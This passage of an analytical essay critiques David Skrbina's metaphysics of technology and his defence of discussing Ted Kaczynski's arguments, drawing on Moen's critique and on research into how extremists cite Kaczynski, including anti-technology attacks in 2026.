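Seng's main criticism is that Skrbina accuses Ellul, Heidegger and the American philosopher Albert Borgmann of lapsing into mysticism, yet his own universal, godlike Techne-Logos, which drives everything, seems no less mystical. The physics in Skrbina's theory partly answers this, since explaining complexity by flows of energy is not mystical. But the criticism holds for the theory's claims about intelligence and purpose, which Skrbina takes from the Greeks and panpsychism rather than from physics.

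Seng was otherwise fairly generous. He thought Skrbina covered the history of the subject very well and had possibly written the first book-length metaphysics of technology. He also valued the book for reviving questions about free will and about purpose in evolution, and expected it to work well in a classroom. PhilArchive's entry for *The Metaphysics of Technology* lists no other review.

### Two phases of technology

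According to Seng, Skrbina treats the growth of technical order as a natural law like gravity, which does not depend on what people do. On Earth it unfolds in two phases. The anthropogenic phase began when people learned to control fire and make simple tools, and lasted until about 1200. Its tools served human purposes and let culture flourish. In the autogenic phase, technology serves its own purposes. This phase is not yet complete, but Skrbina expects it soon to produce self-aware computers, nanomachines and engineered organisms. He expects that technology will then improve itself without human help, and that people will become its servants and raw material.

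Skrbina's choice of 1200 as the dividing line is hard to explain. He associates the date with the early Renaissance, which most historians place later, and the windmills and clocks of the period had no purposes of their own. He gave a later date in the 2019 podcast episode *David Skrbina on Ted Kaczynski, Technological Slavery*, telling the physicist Stephen Hsu and co-host Corey Washington that the system took on a life of its own with the Industrial Revolution, when people gained access to new sources of energy. He also called the system only "semi-autonomous" today, because governments and armies still have some control over how it develops.

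Skrbina had hedged in a similar way in his 2010 introduction to Kaczynski's book, where he wrote that technology "determines or shapes" everything people do. A set of university course notes, *David Skrbina, Introduction to Kaczynski's Technological Slavery*, describes this as close to technological determinism. But saying that technology shapes what people do is very different from saying that it determines what they do. Hardly anyone denies the first claim, so Skrbina needs an argument for the second.

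### The reply to social accounts

Many scholars of technology think instead that people are the main source of change in both machines and society, a view called the social construction of technology. Skrbina takes the philosopher Andrew Feenberg as its representative. In *Questioning Technology*, Feenberg compares belief in technological imperatives to the older belief that markets were a force of nature, and he expects people to give up the first as they gave up the second. He adds in *Critical Constructivism* that technology does not follow a single path set by science, because there are alternative designs to choose from at each stage.

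A more moderate view, the social shaping of technology, holds that technology and people influence each other. Devices push people towards certain ways of acting, but people also use them in ways nobody planned and can learn to use them more wisely.

Skrbina answers both views by saying that anyone who concentrates on what people do with technology will overlook the "larger metaphysical context". As Seng explains the position, human beings are themselves a kind of technology within the pantechnikon, so a society that shapes its machines is one part of the process acting on another. Skrbina was blunter with Marshall, naming Feenberg among critics so mild as to be "almost worthless".

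This reply doesn't address Feenberg's evidence. Even if order does grow by natural law, that law would not determine whether a city builds railways or motorways, since both are complex and use a great deal of energy. People could choose between them, and the choice would matter enormously to the city's residents. Skrbina would do better to argue that such choices never give people control over the general direction of technology. Kaczynski argued this from history and from competition between states and companies, and historians can check such an argument.

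Seng also thought Skrbina's wider view left out too much. Technology made the destruction of the twentieth century possible, but it also cures diseases and connects families across continents, and Seng considered it a serious mistake to ignore the human relationships behind these harms and benefits.

### Can anyone resist a law of nature?

Skrbina told Marshall that people "must" advance technology because the drive to do so is part of the structure of their being. He added that they can oppose it, "at least for awhile", by taking apart the system they have built. He calls this creative reconstruction and thinks it could give them decades, centuries or even millennia more.

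The comparison with gravity leaves some room for this, since cathedrals stand for centuries even though gravity pulls everything down. A law about the universe in the long run need not determine what happens on one planet over a thousand years. But if people can hold technology back for millennia, they have about as much control as any reformer could ask for, and Feenberg could accept a determinism that weak. If the drive is as strong as Skrbina says elsewhere, he has to explain what in human beings enables them to resist it, and he did not explain this to Marshall.

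Skrbina opposes technology because he believes it harms people and the rest of nature, and a reader can agree with that without believing in the pantechnikon. His metaphysics does not give anyone a reason to resist, because if the universe is an intelligent process that creates order, a person might just as well welcome it.

### The hundred-year retreat

The second part of the book, "Praxis", mostly covers earlier critics, the case for determinism, replies to objections and three case studies, according to the publisher's table of contents. The final chapter is on "Technology and Human Destiny". Skrbina described his remedy in more detail to Hsu. He wants people to roll technology back gradually, over about a hundred years, to roughly the level of 1200. He had told Marshall that this would probably mean living without electricity or fossil fuels.

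It would also mean far fewer people. By Skrbina's figures, the world had about 400 million people in 1200 and nearly 8 billion in 2019. He did not set a population target or say how the number would fall in either interview, although he had once suggested to Kaczynski that they work toward a smaller population.

Hsu asked about the children who would again die of diseases such as whooping cough. Skrbina answered that technology causes many modern illnesses, and admitted that it "remains to be seen" whether people would gain or lose overall. He nevertheless put the burden of proof on those who want to continue. When Washington brought up Steven Pinker's argument that life has become longer and less violent, Skrbina replied that more people now suffer because there are more people. Hsu pointed out that Pinker's figures account for population. Skrbina then compared modern society to a perfect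 prison, where nobody gets hurt but everyone is enslaved.

Much of Skrbina's case therefore depends on the psychological harm technology does. He claimed that depression was unknown in the ancient world and that the Greeks had no word for it. Washington doubted this with good reason, since Kaczynski dropped a similar claim from later editions of his own book.

Hsu and Washington pressed him hardest on enforcement, arguing that a country that gave up advanced technology would be at the mercy of one that kept it. Skrbina suggested a worldwide agreement modelled on nuclear disarmament, in which countries would give up the technology together, check on each other and punish cheats. Hsu replied that the powers that now stop others from getting nuclear weapons have large arsenals and satellites. If they gave those up, he said, a small group in North Korea that remembered how to build missiles could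 threaten everyone. Skrbina said the details would have to be worked out.

Washington then asked what would stop people who still had the knowledge from rebuilding. Skrbina thought they would lack the fuel, because the coal and oil near the surface are gone. Hsu doubted that every concentrated source of energy would run out, and noted that the Chinese had produced a good deal of iron and steel long ago. He expected the new society to need a strict ban on invention, perhaps enforced by violence. Skrbina conceded that this was conceivable but left the problem to later generations. The comparison with gravity makes preventing rebuilding the central problem, because a cathedral stays up only while someone maintains it.

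### Where he and Kaczynski part

Skrbina and Kaczynski both think that technology forms one system that is escaping human control, that people evolved for a simpler life, and that society has to give up advanced technology rather than regulate it.

Kaczynski thinks the technological system is a product of history that people could end, while Skrbina thinks technology is a process that began with the universe, so people can only delay it. Kaczynski's claim is easier to defend because it requires no view about stars or atoms, and it gives his followers more to hope for.

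Kaczynski and Skrbina also value different things. Kaczynski puts freedom first and would accept terrible losses for it. Moen, in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, argues that Kaczynski judges technology by standards that make it bad almost automatically, and reads him as preferring any bombed-out world to any future technological civilisation. Skrbina talks more about survival, health and the life of the mind. He told Hsu that ancient Athens had books and a high culture with only simple machines and four or five metals. When Hsu objected that Athens depended on slaves, Skrbina called slavery incidental and pointed to Socrates, whom he described as a poor stonemason. But he allowed that life before agriculture might turn out to be the best people can manage, which brings him close to Kaczynski's view of hunter-gatherers.

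Skrbina's concern for nature has another source, his friend and collaborator, the Polish philosopher Henryk Skolimowski. The abstract on PhilPeople for Skrbina's 2013 paper "Ethics, Eco-Philosophy, and Universal Sympathy" discusses Skolimowski's principle that the world is a sanctuary, not a machine. Kaczynski, by contrast, valued wild nature largely as a place where nobody controls anyone.

Skrbina and Kaczynski disagree most about how to escape the technological system. Kaczynski wanted it to collapse soon, while Skrbina wants a slow, peaceful retreat that does as little harm as possible. Skrbina has not called for violence, though he agreed with Hsu that a utilitarian could in principle justify some deaths to save humanity.

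Skrbina's plan is far more humane than Kaczynski's, but it fits badly with his own theory. He is a stronger determinist than Kaczynski, yet his plan requires much more deliberate control, because every major power would have to follow it for a century. Kaczynski had told him in the letters that people rarely get the society they intend, and by 2019 Skrbina partly agreed. He thought a slow, rational change was unlikely and expected that people would act only after a technological disaster, perhaps one that killed millions. Because a frightened public might just as easily demand better safety technology, he thinks intellectuals must persuade people that technology itself was the cause.

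### Later work and artificial intelligence

Since publishing the book, Skrbina has worked mainly as a teacher and campaigner. When he started at Dearborn in 2003, he found that no University of Michigan campus had ever taught a course called philosophy of technology, so he created one. His course pack later became a textbook, *Confronting Technology* (Skrbina, 2020), which collects readings by writers from Plato to Bill Joy, including Thoreau, Orwell, Heidegger and Kaczynski. It also includes Ray Kurzweil, who welcomes much of what the others fear. Skrbina also taught a graduate course on technology and sustainability at the University of Helsinki in autumn 2020.

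By May 2022, Skrbina had a group called the Anti-Tech Collective, which the podcast episode *Anti-Technology and the Unabomber with David Skrbina* (2022) invited listeners to join. *Radicals Online* (Brown, 2022), a thesis at Southern Illinois University, is about Kaczynski and the collective.

Skrbina has spoken about artificial intelligence in general terms. In the interview with Marshall, from 2017 or later, he listed super-intelligent AI, autonomous robots, killer drones and nanotechnology among the "looming problems" that make a theory of technology urgent. He asked whether technology is already autonomous or soon will be, whether people should try to prevent this, and how anyone could deal with the problems of advanced technology without developing still more of it.

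Skrbina's two phases differ in whose purposes the machines serve. A computer that outperformed any person at running a company would still belong to the first phase if it worked for the owners' ends. Kaczynski's warning in the manifesto requires only that people come to depend on machines' decisions, but Skrbina also has to explain how machines come to have purposes of their own. He could quickly answer with panpsychism, since on his version of it every object already has some kind of mind. However, that would include a medieval plough, so it does not explain why later machines would have their own purposes when earlier tools did not.

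## The dispute over taking a murderer's arguments seriously

Skrbina asked readers to judge the arguments of Kaczynski, a convicted murderer, on their merits, first in his 2010 introduction to *Technological Slavery*. He could have published his own work on metaphysics without defending Kaczynski.

### Three ways of avoiding the arguments

In the introduction, Skrbina complains that even at the height of the case the press attacked Kaczynski's character and hardly mentioned his ideas. He identifies three excuses for this and answers each.

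Some people object that discussing a murderer's ideas dignifies him. Skrbina calls the bombings deplorable and the life sentence right, but replies that prisoners keep their freedom of speech. He adds that Kaczynski earned nothing from the book and that prison staff read all his mail, so he could not pass on secret plans. He also recalls a television documentary about Mark David Chapman, who killed John Lennon. The broadcaster showed it in 2005 despite complaints, although Chapman, in Skrbina's view, had nothing of value to say.

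Kaczynski's right to speak protects him from censors, but it doesn't oblige a publisher to print him or a philosopher to answer him. Skrbina half concedes the point about dignity ("perhaps we do dignify him") but says that the future of children and the natural world matters more. He does not address the more awkward objection that Kaczynski killed people to get readers. Anyone who discusses the manifesto gives him some of what he killed for, and another would-be author might see that killing won Kaczynski an audience.

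Others say that technology is here to stay, and ask whether they are supposed to live in a cave. Skrbina answers that people who have no choice have no freedom, so Kaczynski has already won the argument. He adds that humans have always used tools, that the only question is which ones, and that the ancient Greeks did very well with simple ones. His point about tools is fair, but his point about choice also undermines Kaczynski's call for revolution, because if people cannot give up modern technology, they cannot carry out that revolution.

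The last excuse is to discuss Kaczynski's mental state, upbringing and trial instead of his arguments. Skrbina's example is Time magazine's cover story from the week after the arrest, which he says ignored the substance of Kaczynski's thinking. This is his strongest point, since rejecting a claim because of who makes it is an ad hominem argument. According to the Sydney Review of Books' *‘. . . tell them I’ve gone to America.’*, the novelist Lucy Ellmann wondered in a wry column whether the manifesto merely rationalised murderous impulses. Even if it did, a historian could still check what Kaczynski wrote about cars and cities.

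Skrbina does not always follow his own rule. He attributes the attacks on Kaczynski to simple-minded politicians, "jealous or jaded intellectuals" and apologists for big business, which does not show whether their objections are correct. A killer's state of mind also matters a great deal in deciding how much to blame him.

### Is the logic sound?

Skrbina summarises Kaczynski's case in five steps:

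1. Human beings evolved in primitive, low-tech conditions, which are their natural state.
2. Technological society is radically different and puts unprecedented stress on people and on nature.
3. The stress will get much worse, until the system completely manipulates people and moulds them to its needs.
4. No reform can prevent this.
5. Therefore, people must bring the system to an end.

"The logic is sound", he writes, though he invites readers to challenge the premises.

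To get from the fourth step to the fifth, Kaczynski needs a further premise that a collapse would do less harm than letting the system continue. The first four steps describe only what will happen if it continues. A doctor may know that a tumour will grow and that no drug can shrink it, and still advise against an operation because the patient would probably die during surgery.

Kaczynski argues for the collapse of the technological system in the manifesto, from about paragraph 166. He admits that a sudden breakdown would kill many people, because the world cannot feed its population without advanced technology. But he argues that the breakdown will be worse the larger the system grows, that freedom and dignity can matter more than a long life, and that nobody can be sure the system's survival would cause less suffering. The argument about size works only if the system is going to collapse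 anyway. Uncertainty about suffering is no reason to prefer a collapse. A person can reasonably value freedom and dignity above a long life for himself, but revolutionaries would be making that choice for everyone else.

Skrbina stated the missing premise in 2015, when he wrote that the choice was between "big, but survivable, pain now, or catastrophic pain later". He did not defend it. If the population fell to its level in 1200, which by his figures was about a twentieth of today's, the species might survive but most people would not. He also granted that the odds of success were slim. This makes the premise harder to support, since a failed revolution could cause enormous harm without preventing the later catastrophe.

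Anyone who wanted to support Kaczynski's argument for collapse would have to estimate how many people a collapse would kill, how likely the present course is to end as badly as he feared, and whether a collapse would prevent that outcome or only postpone it. They would then have to say how many deaths a given amount of freedom is worth.

The second step also needs more support than it gets. Skrbina compares two million years of human existence to the life of a 50-year-old man. On that scale, people have lived on farms and in cities for only three months. He imagines taking a hunter-gatherer of that age through a farm, a village and a metropolis in three months, then leaving him in a suburb with a suit and a few dollars. Skrbina acknowledges that nobody alive has made that journey, since people grow up with the machines around them, but he answers that their bodies and minds are still those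 of hunter-gatherers.

He then lists harms, from depression and climate change to road accidents, which he says kill about 1.3 million people a year. Some of these harms are very serious, but he does not weigh road deaths against the lives saved by vaccines and clean water, so his list cannot show that people are worse off overall.

### Publishing, teaching and excusing

The dispute involves three separate questions: whether people may publish and teach Kaczynski's writings, whether his arguments are good, and whether they excuse the killings. Someone can defend teaching the writings but think the arguments are bad, or accept the arguments and still condemn the bombings. Skrbina clearly supports publishing and teaching the writings, and he finds the arguments largely convincing. He says he does not endorse the killings, but some of his remarks come close to excusing them.

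Skrbina's own course at Dearborn is the best-documented example of Kaczynski's work being taught. The textbook that grew out of it includes both Kaczynski and Kurzweil, who disagrees with him. Students elsewhere have compared the manifesto with Thoreau's *Walden* or used it to examine how computers change the way people write.

Young (2012) profiled Skrbina's teaching of these ideas in *The Unabomber's Pen Pal*, for The Chronicle of Higher Education. By then Skrbina was also sending Kaczynski's writings to a private e-mail list and sometimes speaking up for his message. Philosophers often teach views they hold, so this is no reason to stop the course, but it makes opponents such as Kurzweil more important to the reading list.

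Skrbina told the Chronicle that Kaczynski had sent the bombs mainly to force publication of the manifesto, and added, "In a sense he had this larger cause, which is a noble cause." The Washington Examiner's *Mich. Prof* repeated these remarks under a headline with the phrase "potentially a savior". Skrbina had said that if technology turns out to threaten humanity, Kaczynski will have been right about the threat. This is nearly a truism, and it does not imply that Kaczynski was right to kill anyone. But Skrbina said it while explaining why Kaczynski sent the bombs, and a reader could easily take it as an excuse.

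The following year, Thomas Campbell and Michael Lipkin published an essay on Kaczynski in The American Reader, a literary magazine. By Skrbina's account, they called him a paranoid schizophrenic, blamed the attacks on "torturous logic and naked personal resentment", and implied that he had merely repeated Ellul and Mumford. They also described him as "crossing over into the principality of evil", but were struck by how far technology's grip had tightened since his arrest. Skrbina's reply appeared in 2015 in The Wildernist, an online journal.

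Campbell and Lipkin were half right about Kaczynski's sources, since Fleming later found that he had studied Ellul but had not read Mumford. Skrbina was right to object that a diagnosis does not refute an argument. He also challenged their claim that optimism about technology had grown since the 1990s, citing a 2005 survey that classed 51 per cent of North Americans as technological pessimists, but a single survey cannot show a trend. Campbell and Lipkin's charge of evil concerned what Kaczynski did, so it could be right however good his arguments are.

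Skrbina began his reply by describing an American helicopter strike near Jalalabad, Afghanistan, on 4 October 2013. It killed five people, all of them civilians according to local officials, and three of them children. A NATO spokesman said initial reports indicated no civilian casualties. Skrbina asked why those deaths caused so little outrage when people still condemned Kaczynski for killing three men nearly 20 years earlier.

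If ethics demands consistency, as Skrbina says, the consistent response is to condemn both the killing of Afghan civilians and Kaczynski's murders. Skrbina instead compared them in Kaczynski's favour, calling the Afghan deaths pointless but saying that Kaczynski's actions, "deplorable though they may have been", had put the problem of technology before the public. He concluded that people are appalled by Kaczynski "because he won". This counts the publicity as a point in favour of the murders, which is hard to reconcile with his claim in 2010 that the crimes and the ideas should be kept firmly apart.

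Kaczynski maimed David Gelernter, a Yale computer scientist, with a bomb in 1993. In his memoir *Drawing Life* (1997), Gelernter wrote about the attack and objected to the fascination with the bomber. He thought that journalists and intellectuals had become reluctant to call evil by its name. Skrbina's defence of free speech does not answer this complaint, because Gelernter could accept Kaczynski's freedom to publish and still object when educated people found him more interesting than the men he killed.

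### Moen's criticism

In 2019 the philosopher Ole Martin Moen published a detailed critique of Kaczynski's ideas in the journal *Bioethics*. He believed that Skrbina was the only academic philosopher who had discussed them in any detail, and that Skrbina was very sympathetic to them. Moen worked from the manifesto and *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), in which Kaczynski argued more fully that people cannot control technology and explained how a revolution might succeed.

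In Moen's reconstruction, Kaczynski argues that a society cannot control its development because it cannot predict it. Competition also puts anyone who shows restraint at a disadvantage. A country that gives up fossil fuels, for example, leaves more for rivals, who will use them to get ahead. Kaczynski therefore wants a small, committed group to wait for a crisis and then bring the system down. He thinks an anti-technology revolution has a better chance than the socialist ones because its goal is simple and its success would be easy to recognise and hard to undo. He expects a breakdown in the United States to disrupt the whole world economy and give revolutionaries elsewhere an opening. He thinks revolutionaries should have no scruples and should not fear even nuclear war.

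Moen mainly objects that Kaczynski uses a double standard. Kaczynski admits that primitive people were helpless against disease, but says they could accept it stoically because it was nobody's fault. Moen asks why modern people could not be just as stoic about pollution or bureaucracy. Kaczynski worries about power station failures and oppressive officials, but not about droughts or oppressive tribes. Moen concludes that Kaczynski's ethics gives little weight to the harms technology prevents, and therefore to its benefits. Moen points out that average life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century.

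Kaczynski applies the same standard to places untouched by technology. He grants that people may legally live in the wild, but says the opportunity is worthless because society gave it to them. Moen writes that industrial society "simply cannot win" on these terms.

Moen is right that Kaczynski gives disease far too little weight. But the distinction between natural and imposed harms is more reasonable than Moen allows. Many people would rather spend a week snowed in than a week locked in by a neighbour, even if the two weeks were otherwise identical. Kaczynski could argue that being under someone else's control is a harm in itself, and he comes close to this in his letters to Skrbina, which Moen set aside, when he compares modern people to a well-kept house-dog. He would still have to weigh that harm against the deaths of children from infections before vaccines.

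Moen also rejects Kaczynski's claim that without a return to pre-industrial life there are only two possible futures, extinction or a comfortable servitude like that in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Kaczynski offers no argument for this claim, and it is hard to reconcile with his belief that societies cannot foresee their own development. Moen thinks Kaczynski also assumes that both futures are worth avoiding no matter what it takes. He compares this reasoning to that of a prisoner in a concentration camp, who may reasonably try to escape even if he will probably fail, because everything good is outside.

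He thinks the practical plan is no better. To stop anyone from rebuilding, the revolutionaries would presumably have to burn advanced libraries, destroy every computer that held scientific articles, and imprison, brainwash or kill everyone with an advanced scientific education. They would have to do this in every country at about the same time, since by Kaczynski's own reasoning any country that kept its technology would gain an advantage. Kaczynski also recommends that the revolutionaries use modern technology and then give it up, along with the power it brought them.

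Moen nevertheless accepts two of Kaczynski's worries. Nobody can reliably foresee what an invention will lead to, just as nobody foresaw that the printing press would help set off the Reformation. And competing groups have reasons to use a technology before anyone can regulate it. Moen finds similar concerns among defenders of human enhancement, who are usually on the other side of the debate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom fears that a race to build artificial intelligence could end in human extinction. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that people have the moral psychology of small tribes but now hold weapons that could destroy a civilisation.

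Bostrom and Savulescu's remedies are very different from Kaczynski's. They want more research on threats to human survival, stronger institutions and international regulation. Savulescu would add more surveillance and, if feasible, biological means of making people more cooperative. Moen doubts that anyone can say how well this would work, but finds it far more promising than terrorism. He challenges Kaczynski's admirers to defend the double standard openly or reach the same conclusion without it.

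Moen grants that discussing ideas someone spread by violence could make violence look effective. But Kaczynski was already famous, most recently from the television series *Manhunt: Unabomber*, and Moen thinks the worst situation is one in which such ideas are well known and nobody criticises them carefully. He believes philosophers can discourage terrorism by showing exactly where a terrorist's reasoning fails. This answers the worry about rewarding murder better than Skrbina's appeal to free speech does, but it is partly a prediction, and Moen gives no evidence that a careful refutation has ever changed a violent reader's mind.

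### Who cites Kaczynski

Terrorism researchers have found that Kaczynski has admirers he would not have wanted. Barnett compared the manifesto's appeal to environmentalists with the white supremacist Louis Beam's attempts to incite violence on the far right. Many of the people who now quote the manifesto are closer to the far right than to environmentalism.

*Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022), an analysis from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, describes how extremists have used Kaczynski's writing and image. Anders Breivik, who committed the 2011 attacks in Norway, plagiarised Kaczynski's manifesto in his own. The gunman who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022 copied its criticisms of leftists. Eco-fascists on the messaging service Telegram portray Kaczynski as a saint and put his books on reading lists. One small group, the Green Brigade,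 which used his image in its propaganda, carried out an arson attack on a Swedish mink farm in 2020.

ICCT attributes Kaczynski's appeal to his hatred of the left and of modern life, his cabin in the woods, and his wish to increase social tension until the system breaks down. Neo-Nazis who want to hasten the collapse of democracy have a similar strategy. But Kaczynski called Nazism a "kook ideology" and encouraged racial mixing, though partly for tactical reasons.

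These examples show that violent people quote Kaczynski, but they don't show that he made them violent. ICCT notes that self-declared eco-fascist gunmen have attacked the same kinds of people as other far-right killers, rather than pipelines or dams. They seem to have borrowed his insults and his image more than his choice of targets.

Attacks on technology have drawn more attention in 2026. In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) describes the firebombing of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home, sabotage of power supplies in France and Germany, and a shooting in Indianapolis reportedly linked to a planned data centre. He mentions Kaczynski in connection with only one person in these recent cases, a man arrested in Rome on suspicion of planning attacks under Kaczynski's influence. The suspect allegedly ran an Instagram page with over 200,000 followers. The man accused of attacking Altman's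 house was reportedly inspired by Luigi Mangione, who was charged with killing the health-insurance executive Brian Thompson in 2024.

Lubrano also notes that nobody has compiled a full worldwide database of anti-technology attacks, so researchers don't know precisely how fast the attacks are increasing. He warns governments not to treat peaceful critics of AI as extremists, because doing so could strengthen the extremists' case.

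Writing in November in GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), Jordyn Abrams calls Kaczynski the "ideological forefather" of modern anti-technology extremism. She cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This does not show that the fear causes the support, and people can fear technology without having heard of Kaczynski. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026), experts Combs consulted put some of the blame for this extremism on the industry, because talk of AI as inevitable can make people desperate. If they are right, replying that "we've got no choice" could also do harm.

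This research shows a good deal about who cites Kaczynski, but it does not measure whether university courses, journal articles or Skrbina's introduction add to the danger. Researchers would have to find out how attackers first came across the manifesto, and compare people who read it in a class with people who found it on Telegram. ICCT mentions one possible route. The website of Mike Ma, a novelist popular with eco-fascists, carries many of Kaczynski's prison letters, and Skrbina helped bring some of Kaczynski's letters into print, but ICCT does not specify which letters are on the site. Since the manifesto is free online, academic discussion probably gives few people access to it, though it might make Kaczynski look more respectable.

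### Sagar on Kaczynski and Mangione

In *Ted Kaczynski's deadly rationalism*, the political theorist Paul Sagar (2026) thinks the FBI misjudged the manifesto's appeal. Officials expected the public to ignore such a dry text, but Sagar considers it one of the most widely read political works since *The Communist Manifesto*. He points to its steady sales and thousands of favourable Amazon reviews. In November 2026, after the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of Kaczynski's letters spread online because he had predicted that AI would end human-centred mathematics.

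Mangione, one of these readers, reviewed Kaczynski's ideas on Goodreads in January 2024. In his journal he complained that Kaczynski had killed too indiscriminately and so put off ordinary people, and he thought targeted assassinations would work better. He seems to have objected to Kaczynski's choice of victims, but not to killing itself. Sagar notes that both men excelled at technical subjects and came to believe that humans are badly adapted to modern life, but he accepts that probably nobody will ever know how much Kaczynski influenced Mangione.

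Sagar warns that anyone who is only a few premises away from agreeing with Kaczynski has made a serious mistake. This is an unreliable test of whether a view is true. Moen shares several of Kaczynski's premises about prediction and competition but completely rejects the revolution. A reader could even accept the first four of Skrbina's steps and refuse the fifth, because the collapse would kill a large share of the people it was meant to free. The warning is more useful to someone who has followed a series of plausible steps and found that they end in murder, because that person has a very good reason to go back and look for the mistake.
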